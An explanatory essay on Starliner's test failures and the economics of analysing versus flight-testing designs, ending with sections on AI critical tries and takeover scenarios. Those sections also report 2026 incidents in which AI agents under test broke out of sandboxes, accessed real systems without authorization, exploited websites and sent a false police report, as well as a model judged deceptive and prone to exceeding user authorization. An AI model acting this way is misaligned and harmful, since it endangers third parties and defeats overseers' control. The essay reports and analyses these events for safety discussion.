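In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. Each company would own its capsule, sell NASA the transport, and bear most of the loss if it overspent. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* concluded that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and Starliner's use of parts that had already flown on other spacecraft. NASA therefore accepted a schedule that Boeing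 could not meet.

Boeing planned one test flight without a crew and one with a crew before regular service, which it first expected to begin in 2017. Until then, its engineers would test engines, software and parachutes separately and rely on analysis for much of the rest. Boeing tested the escape system from the ground and calculated how it would work in flight, whereas SpaceX sacrificed a Falcon 9 to test its own escape system in flight.

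### The wrong time, December 2019

An Atlas V rocket launched the first Starliner, with nobody aboard, on 20 December 2019. The capsule timed its engine firings using the time it took from the rocket. The rocket sets the correct launch time in the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. NASA explained that a coding error made Starliner read the rocket's clock before that phase had begun.

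The error had no effect until the capsule separated from the rocket. Starliner's software then behaved as if the mission were at a different stage. It missed the burn that should have put the capsule in the right orbit, and it fired the small thrusters far too much. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight, and radio interference made it harder for controllers to send commands. The capsule had used too much propellant to reach the station and landed after two days.

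The clock error led engineers to search the rest of the software for similar mistakes while Starliner was still in orbit, which may have saved the capsule. They found an error affecting the moment before reentry when the crew capsule drops its service module, the section that holds most of its engines and propellant. The two could have collided after separating, possibly causing catastrophic damage to the capsule. Boeing corrected the code before the landing.

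### Why the separate tests passed

Boeing had tested the software in pieces, each covering one part of the mission. According to IPS News, the company never ran the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking as a single test, and the first piece ended when Starliner separated from the rocket. The wrong time made no difference before that point, so the test passed. A test that begins after separation needs a starting time, and it also passes if engineers enter the correct one. Tests split this way don't cover the handovers between parts of the mission.

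Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, told reporters that engineers had split the simulation to avoid one very long computer run (GeekWire).

Testing missed the separation fault for a different reason. Boeing had scheduled the software test while the service module was at another site for a thruster firing. *Boeing didn't conduct end-to-end tests on Starliner before its failed flight* reports that engineers instead connected the software to a flawed emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. A test with an emulator can show that the software matches the engineers' understanding of the hardware, but not that their understanding is correct.

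Mulholland defended the testing as extensive but conceded that more thorough work on the ground could have caught both errors, Spaceflight Now reported. A joint NASA and Boeing review made 80 recommendations. According to New Atlas, 35 concerned documentation and internal reviews, 21 concerned testing and simulation, and only seven called for changes to the code. The reviewers also asked for an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much flight hardware as possible.

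According to SciTechDaily, Boeing then spent several months preparing a five-day simulation of the entire second mission. It also set aside $410 million, mainly to pay for repeating the uncrewed flight. A full-length simulation before the first launch would have cost a small fraction of that.

### Stuck valves and a second flight

In August 2021, during a check before the second launch, 13 of the 24 oxidizer valves in the service module would not open. NASA reported that oxidizer had most likely reacted with moisture, a chemical problem that the software rehearsal could not have revealed. Engineers partly took apart three valves and left another untouched to preserve the evidence. Boeing replaced the service module, and the launch slipped by nine months.

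The second Starliner reached the station in May 2022 and returned safely, but three of its thrusters failed on the way there. Engineers could not inspect the thrusters afterwards because they were on the service module, which separates before reentry and burns up.

They already suspected overheating. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures for which Boeing had qualified them. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight without resolving the heating. Shuttle managers had reasoned in much the same way about burned O-rings. According to Aerospace America, Isaacman later said that the investigations of the first two flights often stopped short of the cause and that some settled on the wrong one.

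### Five thrusters near the station

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. Shortly before launch, engineers had discovered that the propulsion system lacked the backups NASA required for the burn that brings the capsule home, a flaw that had been in the design since early development. They also knew that the system was leaking some of the helium that pushes propellant to the thrusters. In flight, seven of the eight helium manifolds (branching pipes) in the service module leaked. According to the summary in SpaceQ (2026), investigators blamed seals that were slightly the wrong size and that the oxidizer had degraded.

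As Starliner approached the station, its software shut down five thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers was outside the permitted range. The capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over its orientation. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked. Investigators later supported the decision to continue because backing away or returning directly to Earth could have made the thruster problem worse.

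Heat was the main suspect. Each short pulse of a thruster warms the valve that feeds it. If the valve gets hot enough, some of the oxidizer boils before it reaches the chamber, and a soft Teflon seal inside the valve can bulge into the passage. For a liquid passing through a narrow opening, the flow is roughly

ṁ ∝ A √(ρ Δp)

where A is the area of the opening, ρ the density of the fluid and Δp the pressure difference across it. Suppose that bubbles halve the density and the seal blocks a fifth of the opening. The flow drops to about 57 percent of normal (0.8 × √0.5). The thruster then has too little oxidizer, and its chamber pressure falls.

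In July 2024 engineers at White Sands in New Mexico fired a new thruster in more than 1,000 pulses, simulating one of the harshest sequences between launch and docking (Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024)). They also simulated the return flight several times. The thruster lost thrust much as those in orbit had, and when engineers opened it they found a swollen seal. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, said in The Space Review that the result "upped the level of discomfort". But a permanently deformed seal would not easily explain why one thruster in orbit had fallen to 80 percent of its rated thrust and later recovered to 98 percent. NASA could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

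NASA therefore brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, after 93 days. A different thruster, on the crew capsule itself, failed during the descent. Astronauts aboard would have survived the landing, but investigators concluded that they would have died if the one remaining backup for that direction had also failed. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, more than nine months after they had left.

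### The investigation

NASA published its investigators' 312-page report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Isaacman wrote to staff that the costs had exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold and that concern for the programme's reputation had kept managers from declaring a mishap earlier (EarthSky). NASA's auditors put the delay at 21 months and blamed ambiguous rules.

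The investigators named three organisational root causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to know the vehicle well. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters ran outside the conditions they were qualified for. NASA also wanted two working capsules so much that it accepted greater risks. New Space Economy adds that engineers relied too heavily on designs approved for other uses.

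The schedule made this worse. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, a planned launch date was no more than six months away, which left little room for a long test. During the debate over the return, some engineers felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

Boeing paid for much of the delay. It recorded a charge of $93 million in one quarter of 2022 (eoPortal's *Starliner CST-100 (Crew Space Transportation-100)*), and by February 2025 it was, according to Wikipedia's *Boeing Starliner*, at least $2 billion over budget, which is nearly half the original price. NASA has paid too, and its auditors questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, partly for flights that may never take place.

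### More uncrewed flights than Dragon

Starliner made more uncrewed test flights to orbit than Crew Dragon did before carrying people.

| | Starliner | Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed orbital flights before the first crew | 2 | 1 |
| Escape test during a real ascent | No | Yes |
| Earlier launches of a cargo version | 0 | 22 |
| Time from first uncrewed flight to first crew | 54 months | 15 months |

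SpaceX's most important advantage over Boeing was its flight experience. It had been sending cargo Dragons to orbit since 2010 and had lost one, on the CRS-7 mission. Crew Dragon was largely a new design, but it kept the cargo capsule's small manoeuvring thrusters. These are mounted on the part that returns to Earth, so SpaceX's engineers could examine them after every flight. Boeing had no comparable history, and Starliner's service-module thrusters did not return to Earth.

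More flights of Starliner might not have helped, though, because the two uncrewed tests had already exposed the weakness. Thrusters failed on both, and NASA and Boeing then flew a crew without having found the cause.

### Did the method fail, or did Boeing skip part of it?

One could see Starliner as a failure of analysis-first development. Despite Boeing's experience and NASA's reviewers, every flight revealed serious, unexpected problems. The best evidence for this view is that the return burn lacked a backup. Finding this flaw required only a careful reading of the design, not a flight or ground test, but nobody found it for years.

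The other faults mostly suggest that work was left undone. A full-length simulation would probably have exposed the clock error, and a software test with the real service module would probably have exposed the separation error. Within weeks of the crewed launch, engineers reproduced the loss of thrust on the ground with a thruster that had never flown. They had data from the flight to guide them, but there had been earlier signs of trouble. Three thrusters had failed on the way to the station two years before, and the warnings about heat were even older. The stuck valves are harder to attribute to neglected work, since nobody seems to have suspected moisture before 2021.

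This second reading is better supported, but it can be used to excuse too much, because after almost any failure someone can name a ground test that would have caught it. The reading is fair only if engineers had reason to run the test beforehand, as they did for the software and the thrusters. A company on a fixed-price contract also saves money immediately by skipping a test, and bears the cost only if a fault appears. Analysis-first development depends on someone insisting on the missing test, and NASA had chosen to supervise lightly.

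### The plan for 2027 and 2028

Starliner had not flown again by early December 2026. The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry only cargo. Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the capsule is assembled and due to launch in January 2027. Boeing has added heat barriers and metal parts that draw heat away from the thrusters, and has changed the software so that the thrusters pulse less often. These changes cut thruster temperatures by about 55 °C in ground tests. The flight recorder will also take readings more often, because investigators found the old rate too low to diagnose faults easily.

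Astronauts are to fly on Starliner-2 in 2028. An Associated Press report carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti puts the extra cost to NASA at about $359 million. This includes certifying a new rocket, because production of the Atlas V has ended. NASA cut its firm order to four operational flights in November 2025 but again intends to buy all six. The International Space Station is due to retire around 2030, but Isaacman expects commercial stations to need crews after that, and SpaceX plans to withdraw Dragon.

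Boeing is also redesigning the thruster valves to hold the seals in place, but will not finish until after Starliner-1 flies, according to Mynavi News' *ボーイングの宇宙船「スターライナー」、2028年の有人飛行再開をめざす* (2026). Unless NASA adds another uncrewed flight, the new valves will first fly in space with astronauts aboard.

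## When building and breaking beats analysis

Boeing would have saved money by simulating Starliner's whole first mission before flying it, whereas SpaceX was right to crash Falcon 9 stages it would otherwise have thrown away. Much of the difference is in how much a fault costs in flight compared with finding it on the ground.

### The break-even cost of a flight

A simple model shows how the two costs trade off. It uses invented figures and describes no real rocket.

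A new design has k hidden faults, each bad enough to destroy the vehicle. Every failed flight exposes one fault, which engineers then repair. Each flight costs C, which covers the vehicle, any damage outside the programme and the delay before the next attempt. A developer who flies first needs k failures and one success, and pays

(k + 1)C

A developer who analyses first spends A on each fault and finds it with probability f. Each fault that analysis misses still costs a flight, so the average bill is

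kA + ((1 − f)k + 1)C

Flying first costs k(fC − A) more than analysing first. Analysing first is cheaper whenever A is less than fC, because it saves a flight with probability f.

If a design has ten faults, and analysis costs $50 million per fault with an 80 percent chance of finding each one, analysis and flight testing cost the same when a flight costs $62.5 million.

| Cost of each flight | Flying first | Analysing first |
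|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $440 million | $620 million |
| $62.5 million | $687.5 million | $687.5 million |
| $100 million | $1,100 million | $800 million |

Delay can add as much to the cost of a failure as hardware does. If the vehicle costs $40 million and the staff cost $20 million a month, flying once a month brings C, the cost of a failed flight, to $60 million, and flying first is still slightly cheaper than analysis. If each flight takes two months to prepare, C is $80 million and analysis is cheaper. SpaceX's row of half-finished prototypes in Texas therefore lowered the cost of a failure by shortening the delay, just as cheap steel lowered it by reducing the cost of the vehicle.

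The number of faults does not affect the break-even point, but only because the model assumes a fixed analysis cost per fault. In practice, analysts do not know where the faults are, so they have to check sound parts too. If a full analysis costs $500 million whatever it finds, and the design has only three faults, flying first at $100 million a flight costs $400 million, while analysing first costs $660 million. A builder making small changes to a proven rocket has less reason to repeat the whole analysis than one starting with a new design.

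### When there is no second try

When an attempt allows no recovery from failure, the developer needs a vehicle with no faults left, and the cost of extra flights is irrelevant. In the model, analysis finds each fault with a probability of 0.8, so its chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require a probability of about 0.99 for each fault.

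If a second review costs another $500 million and finds 80 percent of what the first missed, the chance that the vehicle has no remaining flaws rises to 66 percent. A third review raises it to 92 percent, for a total of $1.5 billion. These gains depend on the reviews being independent. Boeing could have run Starliner's separation software on its flawed emulator many more times without finding the fault.

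Spare vehicles also improve the odds. After one round of analysis, a developer who can tolerate one failure has a 38 percent chance of success, and one who can tolerate two has a 68 percent chance. NASA did not have this option because it had no spare SLS.

A lack of money can also make an attempt critical. Without the money for a fourth Falcon 1, SpaceX could not have used what it learned from its third failure.

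When a vehicle carries people, its developer cannot accept losing it in order to learn from the failure. Uncrewed flights can expose faults first, and an escape system can make some of the remaining ones survivable. Neither helps with a fault that appears only when the crew is beyond rescue, such as an ascent engine that fails to restart on the Moon.

### How much each failure teaches

Real failures do not always remove exactly one fault. If each failed flight removes m faults on average, analysis is cheaper when

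A < fC / m

A flight is better value if it exposes two faults, as Starship's Flight 12 did at separation. With m = 2 and flights at $100 million each, flying first costs $600 million and analysing first costs $700 million, reversing the original result.

When one fault ends a flight before others can appear, each flight reveals few faults, and ten faults spread along the flight may take ten flights to find. Analysts, however, can study ascent, separation and reentry at the same time.

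Poor diagnosis lowers m further. Erat and Kavadias (2008), in *Sequential Testing of Product Designs*, note that researchers describe prototyping as a cycle of designing, building, testing and analysing in order to stress the importance of analysis. If engineers can explain only half of their failures, m is 0.5. Flying first then costs $840 million, even at $40 million a flight, while analysing first costs $700 million. After the N1's second launch, its engineers could not agree on what had destroyed the oxygen pump.

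Bad repairs have the same effect. If engineers diagnose every failure but half of their repairs introduce a new fault, each flight removes half a fault on average. SpaceX's switch to helium after SN8 was one such repair. A major redesign can reset the fault count, as Starship's did. If analysts' repairs introduce new faults just as often, both methods take more work, but the break-even point doesn't change.

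### Unrealistic tests and other people's costs

In the model, the search also ends with the first successful flight. But a fault that occurs on one flight in ten will usually not appear on that flight, and some faults appear only in conditions that the test flights never reach.

Suppose that three of the ten faults appear only in service, where each destroys $300 million worth of rocket and payload. At $40 million a test flight, flying first now costs $1,220 million, because test flights reveal only seven of the faults. Analysing first costs $776 million if analysis is as good at finding the service faults as the others. But ground tests can miss such faults, as they did with Orion's heat shield.

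C should include costs that fall on other people, but a company may count only its own. If a flight costs the company $50 million and costs airlines, neighbours and others $30 million, flying first saves the company $100 million but costs the others an extra $240 million. The total cost is then $140 million higher than if the company had analysed first. Liability, insurance and fees can shift some of the others' costs back to the company. The risk of injuring the public is treated differently, because the FAA caps the risk to people on the ground however much a company might gain from the test.

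### Choosing fault by fault

Some faults take more effort to analyse than others, although the discussion so far has assumed equal effort. Engineers can calculate the load of 33 engines on bare concrete fairly easily, but they struggle to predict how a new fuel line will vibrate in flight.

Suppose analysis costs $10 million per fault for five of the ten faults and has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. For the other five, it costs $90 million per fault and has a 65 percent chance. The averages are the same as before. If the developer analyses only the cheaper five and leaves the rest to flight, the total cost at $100 million a flight is $675 million, compared with $800 million for analysing everything and $1,100 million for analysing nothing. At $40 million a flight, the total is $300 million, which is also less than the cost of analysing everything or nothing.

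Early flights can also improve the analysis that follows. If measurements from two failed flights cut the cost of analysis to $30 million per fault and raise the chance of finding each fault to 90 percent, flying twice and then analysing costs $392 million when a flight costs $40 million and $620 million when it costs $100 million. These gains are assumptions, but the companies that GAO studied in 2023 do feed measurements from physical prototypes back into their computer models. The chip company NVIDIA trains its engineers not to trust a simulator until it has matched real tests. Danfoss told GAO that it could try 500 designs in a computer model in the time that five took by traditional methods.

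Testing the whole product still found faults that tests of its parts had missed. Microsoft discovered a problem with the hinge of its Surface Duo only when it dropped the assembled device. But dropping another Surface Duo costs very little, so the example is better evidence for testing whole systems than for losing rockets to do it. GAO also had no comparison group of firms using linear development, so its study cannot show how much iteration saved.

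### How many prototypes to build at once

A developer that decides to test hardware must also choose how many versions to test before looking at the results. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, modelled this choice. An engineer has N candidate designs, one of which is right, and each test shows whether a candidate is the right one. Testing many at once saves time, while testing a few at a time may make the rest unnecessary. The best number of rounds is approximately

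n = ½ + √(¼ + 2cN/d)

rounded down, where c is the cost of a test and d is the cost of the delay in each round.

If there are ten equally likely candidates, each test costs $20 million and each round adds $40 million in delay costs, the formula gives three rounds. Testing five candidates, then three, then two costs $206 million on average, compared with $240 million for testing all ten at once and $330 million for testing them one by one. If each test cost $400 million, testing one at a time would be cheapest. Larger batches work better when tests are less reliable, because engineers learn less by waiting for each result.

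The F-1 engineers had a similar problem when they chose among patterns of injector holes and baffles. The model fits hidden faults less well, because ten identical rockets all carry the same fault. Thomke and Bell (2001) come closer to this problem in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, where they treat each test as a source of information about problems in a design and ask when to test, how often and how realistically.

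Loch and colleagues also show why independent parts need fewer tests. If a design has ten parts with three options each, engineers can check every option in 30 tests when the parts do not affect one another. If every part affects every other, there are 59,049 combinations to test. The advantage shrinks quickly if even one function depends on all the parts. A rocket has several such functions, including its weight and how it vibrates.

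### NASA and SpaceX compared

In the best-known statistical comparison, *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022), Ansar and Flyvbjerg examined 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. They concluded that SpaceX's approach was ten times cheaper and twice as fast.

| Average across missions with data | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 90% | 1.1% |
| Share of projects over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
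| Time from commitment to completion | 82 months | 49 months |
| Schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |

The gap in cost overruns is the hardest to interpret. NASA's overruns are measured against its own estimate when it decided to go ahead, while SpaceX's are measured against the price in the customer's contract, because the company did not publish its internal costs. If SpaceX spent more than planned on a fixed-price job, it absorbed the loss and the overrun did not appear in the data. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this favours SpaceX. They checked whether the company could have charged a tenth of its true costs and stayed solvent, but that check would not rule out a smaller subsidy.

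The missions also differ. NASA's include one-off scientific spacecraft such as Mars Observer, which carried eight instruments and took 17 years to plan and build, while SpaceX mostly launches other organisations' payloads. The SpaceX sample is small, with cost data for 16 missions and schedule data for 15. The difference in schedule overruns was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that SpaceX kept to its schedules better than NASA did.

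The paper also gives March 2006 as the date of Falcon 1's first successful launch, but its own timeline lists that flight as a failure. The first success came two and a half years later. The error matters because the paper measures speed by the time to the first successful launch.

Even if all the figures were exact, they would not isolate the effect of test to failure. Ansar and Flyvbjerg compare one-off projects with "platforms", designs that a company builds repeatedly and extends step by step. They say SpaceX learned a great deal from its failures, but a company could also build a thoroughly analysed rocket in large numbers, as Rocket Lab nearly does with Electron.

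### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) initially estimated that developing Falcon 9 would have cost NASA $3,977 million under its traditional approach and $1,695 million under a more commercial one, in 2010 dollars. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk put the actual cost at just over $300 million.

NASA then visited SpaceX, corrected its inputs and ran the model again. The new estimate was $1,383 million under a cost-plus contract and $443 million at a fixed price. The corrections closed most of the original gap, partly because SpaceX had reused more hardware from Falcon 1 than NASA had assumed.

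The fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises, which together account for just over half of the remaining difference between the two contract types. A company must still pay for surprises under a fixed price, so that part of the saving may be an accounting difference. The rest depends on assumptions about oversight, stable requirements, efficient teams, lean management and steady funding. The cheaper case also assumes more disciplined early studies and systems engineering, which are features of analysis-first development, and none of the listed assumptions involves flying vehicles until they break.

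NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX's actual costs were so low. SpaceX credited a small workforce, little subcontracting and limited infrastructure. It estimated that every dollar it sent to an outside supplier cost $3 to $5 once it counted the supplier's overhead and profit. The NASA model's database contained no commercial projects, so it gave little basis for predicting how such a company would perform.

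Musk's $300 million figure also leaves out the cost of some of the learning that Falcon 9 relied on. His total for the company, about $800 million, includes five Falcon 1 flights, two Falcon 9 flights, the Dragon capsule, launch sites and a factory. Even that is well below NASA's revised cost-plus estimate, which strongly suggests that SpaceX was cheaper. Fixed-price contracts alone cannot explain the lower cost, since The Space Review points out that they did not produce similar results for other companies, including Boeing with Starliner.

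### Is iteration always cheaper?

Neither comparison shows that iteration is always cheaper. Falcon 9 is the best documented case of low development cost, but SpaceX did not develop its ascent by losing rockets. No Falcon 9 was lost during ascent in the first 18 flights, although SpaceX had earlier lost three of the much smaller Falcon 1s. SpaceX could afford to lose vehicles because it built them cheaply, which does not show that losing them reduced their cost. Starship has been much more expensive to develop, and studies of successful companies leave out those that iterated and went bankrupt.

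Falcon 9 also shows that the best approach can vary within a single rocket. Each landing crash cost SpaceX so little that few analyses could have saved more than they cost. The CRS-7 failure, probably caused by a broken strut, destroyed a rocket and a Dragon and stopped launches for almost six months. Pulling a large sample of struts until they broke would have cost far less.

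## Do AI training runs meet the same conditions?

SpaceX could have tested hundreds of struts to failure because a broken strut hurts nobody and a replacement costs little. AI companies also learn from failures, but some researchers expect them to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and fear that a single failure with it could leave no chance to try again. Since the first full Starship broke up in flight in April 2023, people on both sides of this argument have used SpaceX as an example.

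### The dispute after Starship's first flight

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, made the comparison on Twitter soon after the launch. He was writing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. In his view, a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so its developers could not fix the fault and try again. Musk would have faced a similar task if he had needed to land Starship safely on its first flight. Yudkowsky meant that people cannot do such things when they have to succeed the first time, not that Musk should have managed it.

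Many readers took the post as criticism of SpaceX. Critics of the post, including the investor Paul Graham, replied that the company had not needed to succeed. It lost a prototype with nobody aboard and wrecked its own launch mount, and it could absorb both losses. When a developer accepts a failure to save time, that failure is weak evidence of what it could achieve if failure were unacceptable.

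Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted the comparison for the sake of argument and asked how much more it would cost to succeed the first time. He thought an extra 10 percent would be manageable, a doubling would be a problem but far from hopeless, and a tenfold increase would be politically hard to get anyone to pay for. He could infer from the failed launch only that avoiding every failure would have cost SpaceX at least 1 percent more, and perhaps 10 percent.

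By the end of the year in which SLS first flew, NASA had spent roughly one and a half times as much on it as SpaceX had spent on Starship before Flight 12. The rockets differ so much that this ratio gives only a rough idea of what it costs to succeed the first time, but it is much closer to two than to ten. In the last section's invented example, tripling the spending on reviews was enough to make a faultless vehicle likely.

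Christiano also objected that the argument conflated a developer that has no opportunity to experiment with one that can experiment but has no second try if the real attempt fails. NASA was in the second position with SLS, which it tested heavily on the ground but could not quickly replace.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with Yudkowsky about superintelligence but thought the Starship example did not convey the point. He added that SpaceX had taken a bigger risk than its defenders admitted, because the FAA grounded Starship and could in principle have ended the programme. SpaceX launched before its water-cooled pad was ready even though it was hardly in a race, and he expected AI companies, which are in a race, to feel more pressure to release systems early.

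### Critical tries

Yudkowsky returned to spaceflight in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), with examples in which nobody could try again. One is NASA's loss of Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, so the engineers could not fix the error with another update.

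His other probe, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

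Yudkowsky accepts that experiments with weaker AI systems are useful. He objects that every safe experiment uses a system that cannot kill everyone, and developers must then apply the results to one that can. He compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The person may behave well because stealing ten dollars is not worth the trouble.

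The space examples only partly support Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, Viking 1, succeeded, and Yudkowsky accepts that probes built by careful engineers succeed more often than not. His pessimism therefore also depends on the claim that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood physics and chemistry. Rocketdyne made up for weak theory by testing full-size F-1 injectors on a stand, but Yudkowsky thinks AI developers will have no safe way to test a superintelligence at full scale.

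The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to define the problem more exactly. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if an AI system tried. The first critical try is the first time any AI has this advantage, because from then on human survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. He distinguishes four versions:

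| Who could take over | How hard it is to prevent |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to hold others in check |
| Many AIs seeking power at about the same time without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting their communications does not help |
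| Many AIs seeking power over a long period without coordinating | Easier, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith recommends trying to ensure that no AI ever has the advantage alone. He also notes that a critical try is not always frightening, since anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water bets their life that it isn't poisoned, and that bet is very safe. People can succeed at difficult things the first time by practising in safer settings that are similar enough, as they did with the Moon landing. Apollo 11 fits this description because earlier crews had rehearsed with the lunar module. The worry about AI must therefore rest on the claim that its safer tests are not similar enough to the critical try.

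Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you have to get it right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything useful beforehand". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, each with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks work with weaker systems can lower that chance considerably. Researchers could, for example, study how those systems misbehave or have them do some of the safety research. How much this helps depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

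Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. In the same discussion he guessed that developers would have a two in three chance of getting through one such try if nothing else made it harder. If the tries were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be 44 percent for two tries and 13 percent for five. If preparation of the kind Marks describes cut the risk of each try to one in ten, the chance of getting through five would rise to 59 percent. Even large gains from earlier systems may not be enough if there are many critical tries.

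Kokotajlo also suggested that developers could make a try less of a first by testing under conditions very close to the real ones, or less critical by adding layers of monitoring to limit the damage from a failure. Both approaches depend on conditions that also determine whether test to failure works for rockets.

### What a failed run costs

Developers usually train a language model in two main steps. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A bad result doesn't damage the computers, and developers can go back to an earlier saved version of the model, whereas SpaceX cannot restore a Starship after a crash.

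In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. OpenAI still hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company lost some training work and a product launch but kept the base model, which was the most reusable part.

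Developers can also run small trials first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied the behaviour of models from smaller runs. Small trials can save money. If a full run costs $500 million and each trial uses 1 percent as much computing, twenty trials cost $100 million. If those trials have a one in four chance of preventing a failed full run, they save $125 million on average, before counting the delay.

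Delays and security measures may cost more than the computing a failed run wastes. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from moving its research into more secure environments, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. An AI company can therefore discard many small trials but few of its largest runs, even though a failed run leaves more behind than a crashed rocket does.

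### Iterative deployment and who bears the loss

SpaceX tested Falcon 9 landings only after the rocket had done its job for the customer, whereas AI companies do much of their learning while customers are using the product. In this approach, called iterative deployment, companies release successive models and correct them in response to what happens. OpenAI wrote in *Safety at every step* that building safe AI "isn't one and done" and that real-world feedback helps to make its systems safer.

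The case for iterative deployment is that use exposes faults too rare to appear in testing. If a fault causes harm in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests 1,000 conversations has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. If users have 100 million conversations a day, it will cause harm about 100 times a day. The company will probably notice quickly, but only after users have been harmed. Because the same model serves everyone, one fault can also appear everywhere at once, whereas a defect in one rocket destroys only that rocket.

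The developer can usually limit the harm afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, because other people already hold copies.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more gradual route, in which a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. SpaceX similarly progressed from short hops to landings in the ocean and then on ships, with more at risk at each stage.

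OpenAI does not rely on learning from use for every kind of failure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets criteria for the dangers the company prepares for in advance, which include being severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, so testing that model had itself become a danger.

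### Agents that reached outside systems

Gravity and wind determine where rocket debris falls, so engineers can calculate in advance which area to clear. AI developers try to contain tests by running models in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside world. The models are often agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In 2026, agents under test at several organisations reached real systems belonging to other people.

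In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A misconfigured test environment run by another company had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. In all these Claude tests, the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks so that testers could measure their capabilities.

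Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: they reasoned towards conclusions that suited the task, and they were willing to do harm to complete it. The company halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also installed software that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

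A wider review then found more cases. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that agents looking for information had exploited weaknesses in websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to flawed training environments that may have rewarded finding loopholes, a problem known as reward hacking.

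OpenAI's improvements after July also proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got through a gap in the network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

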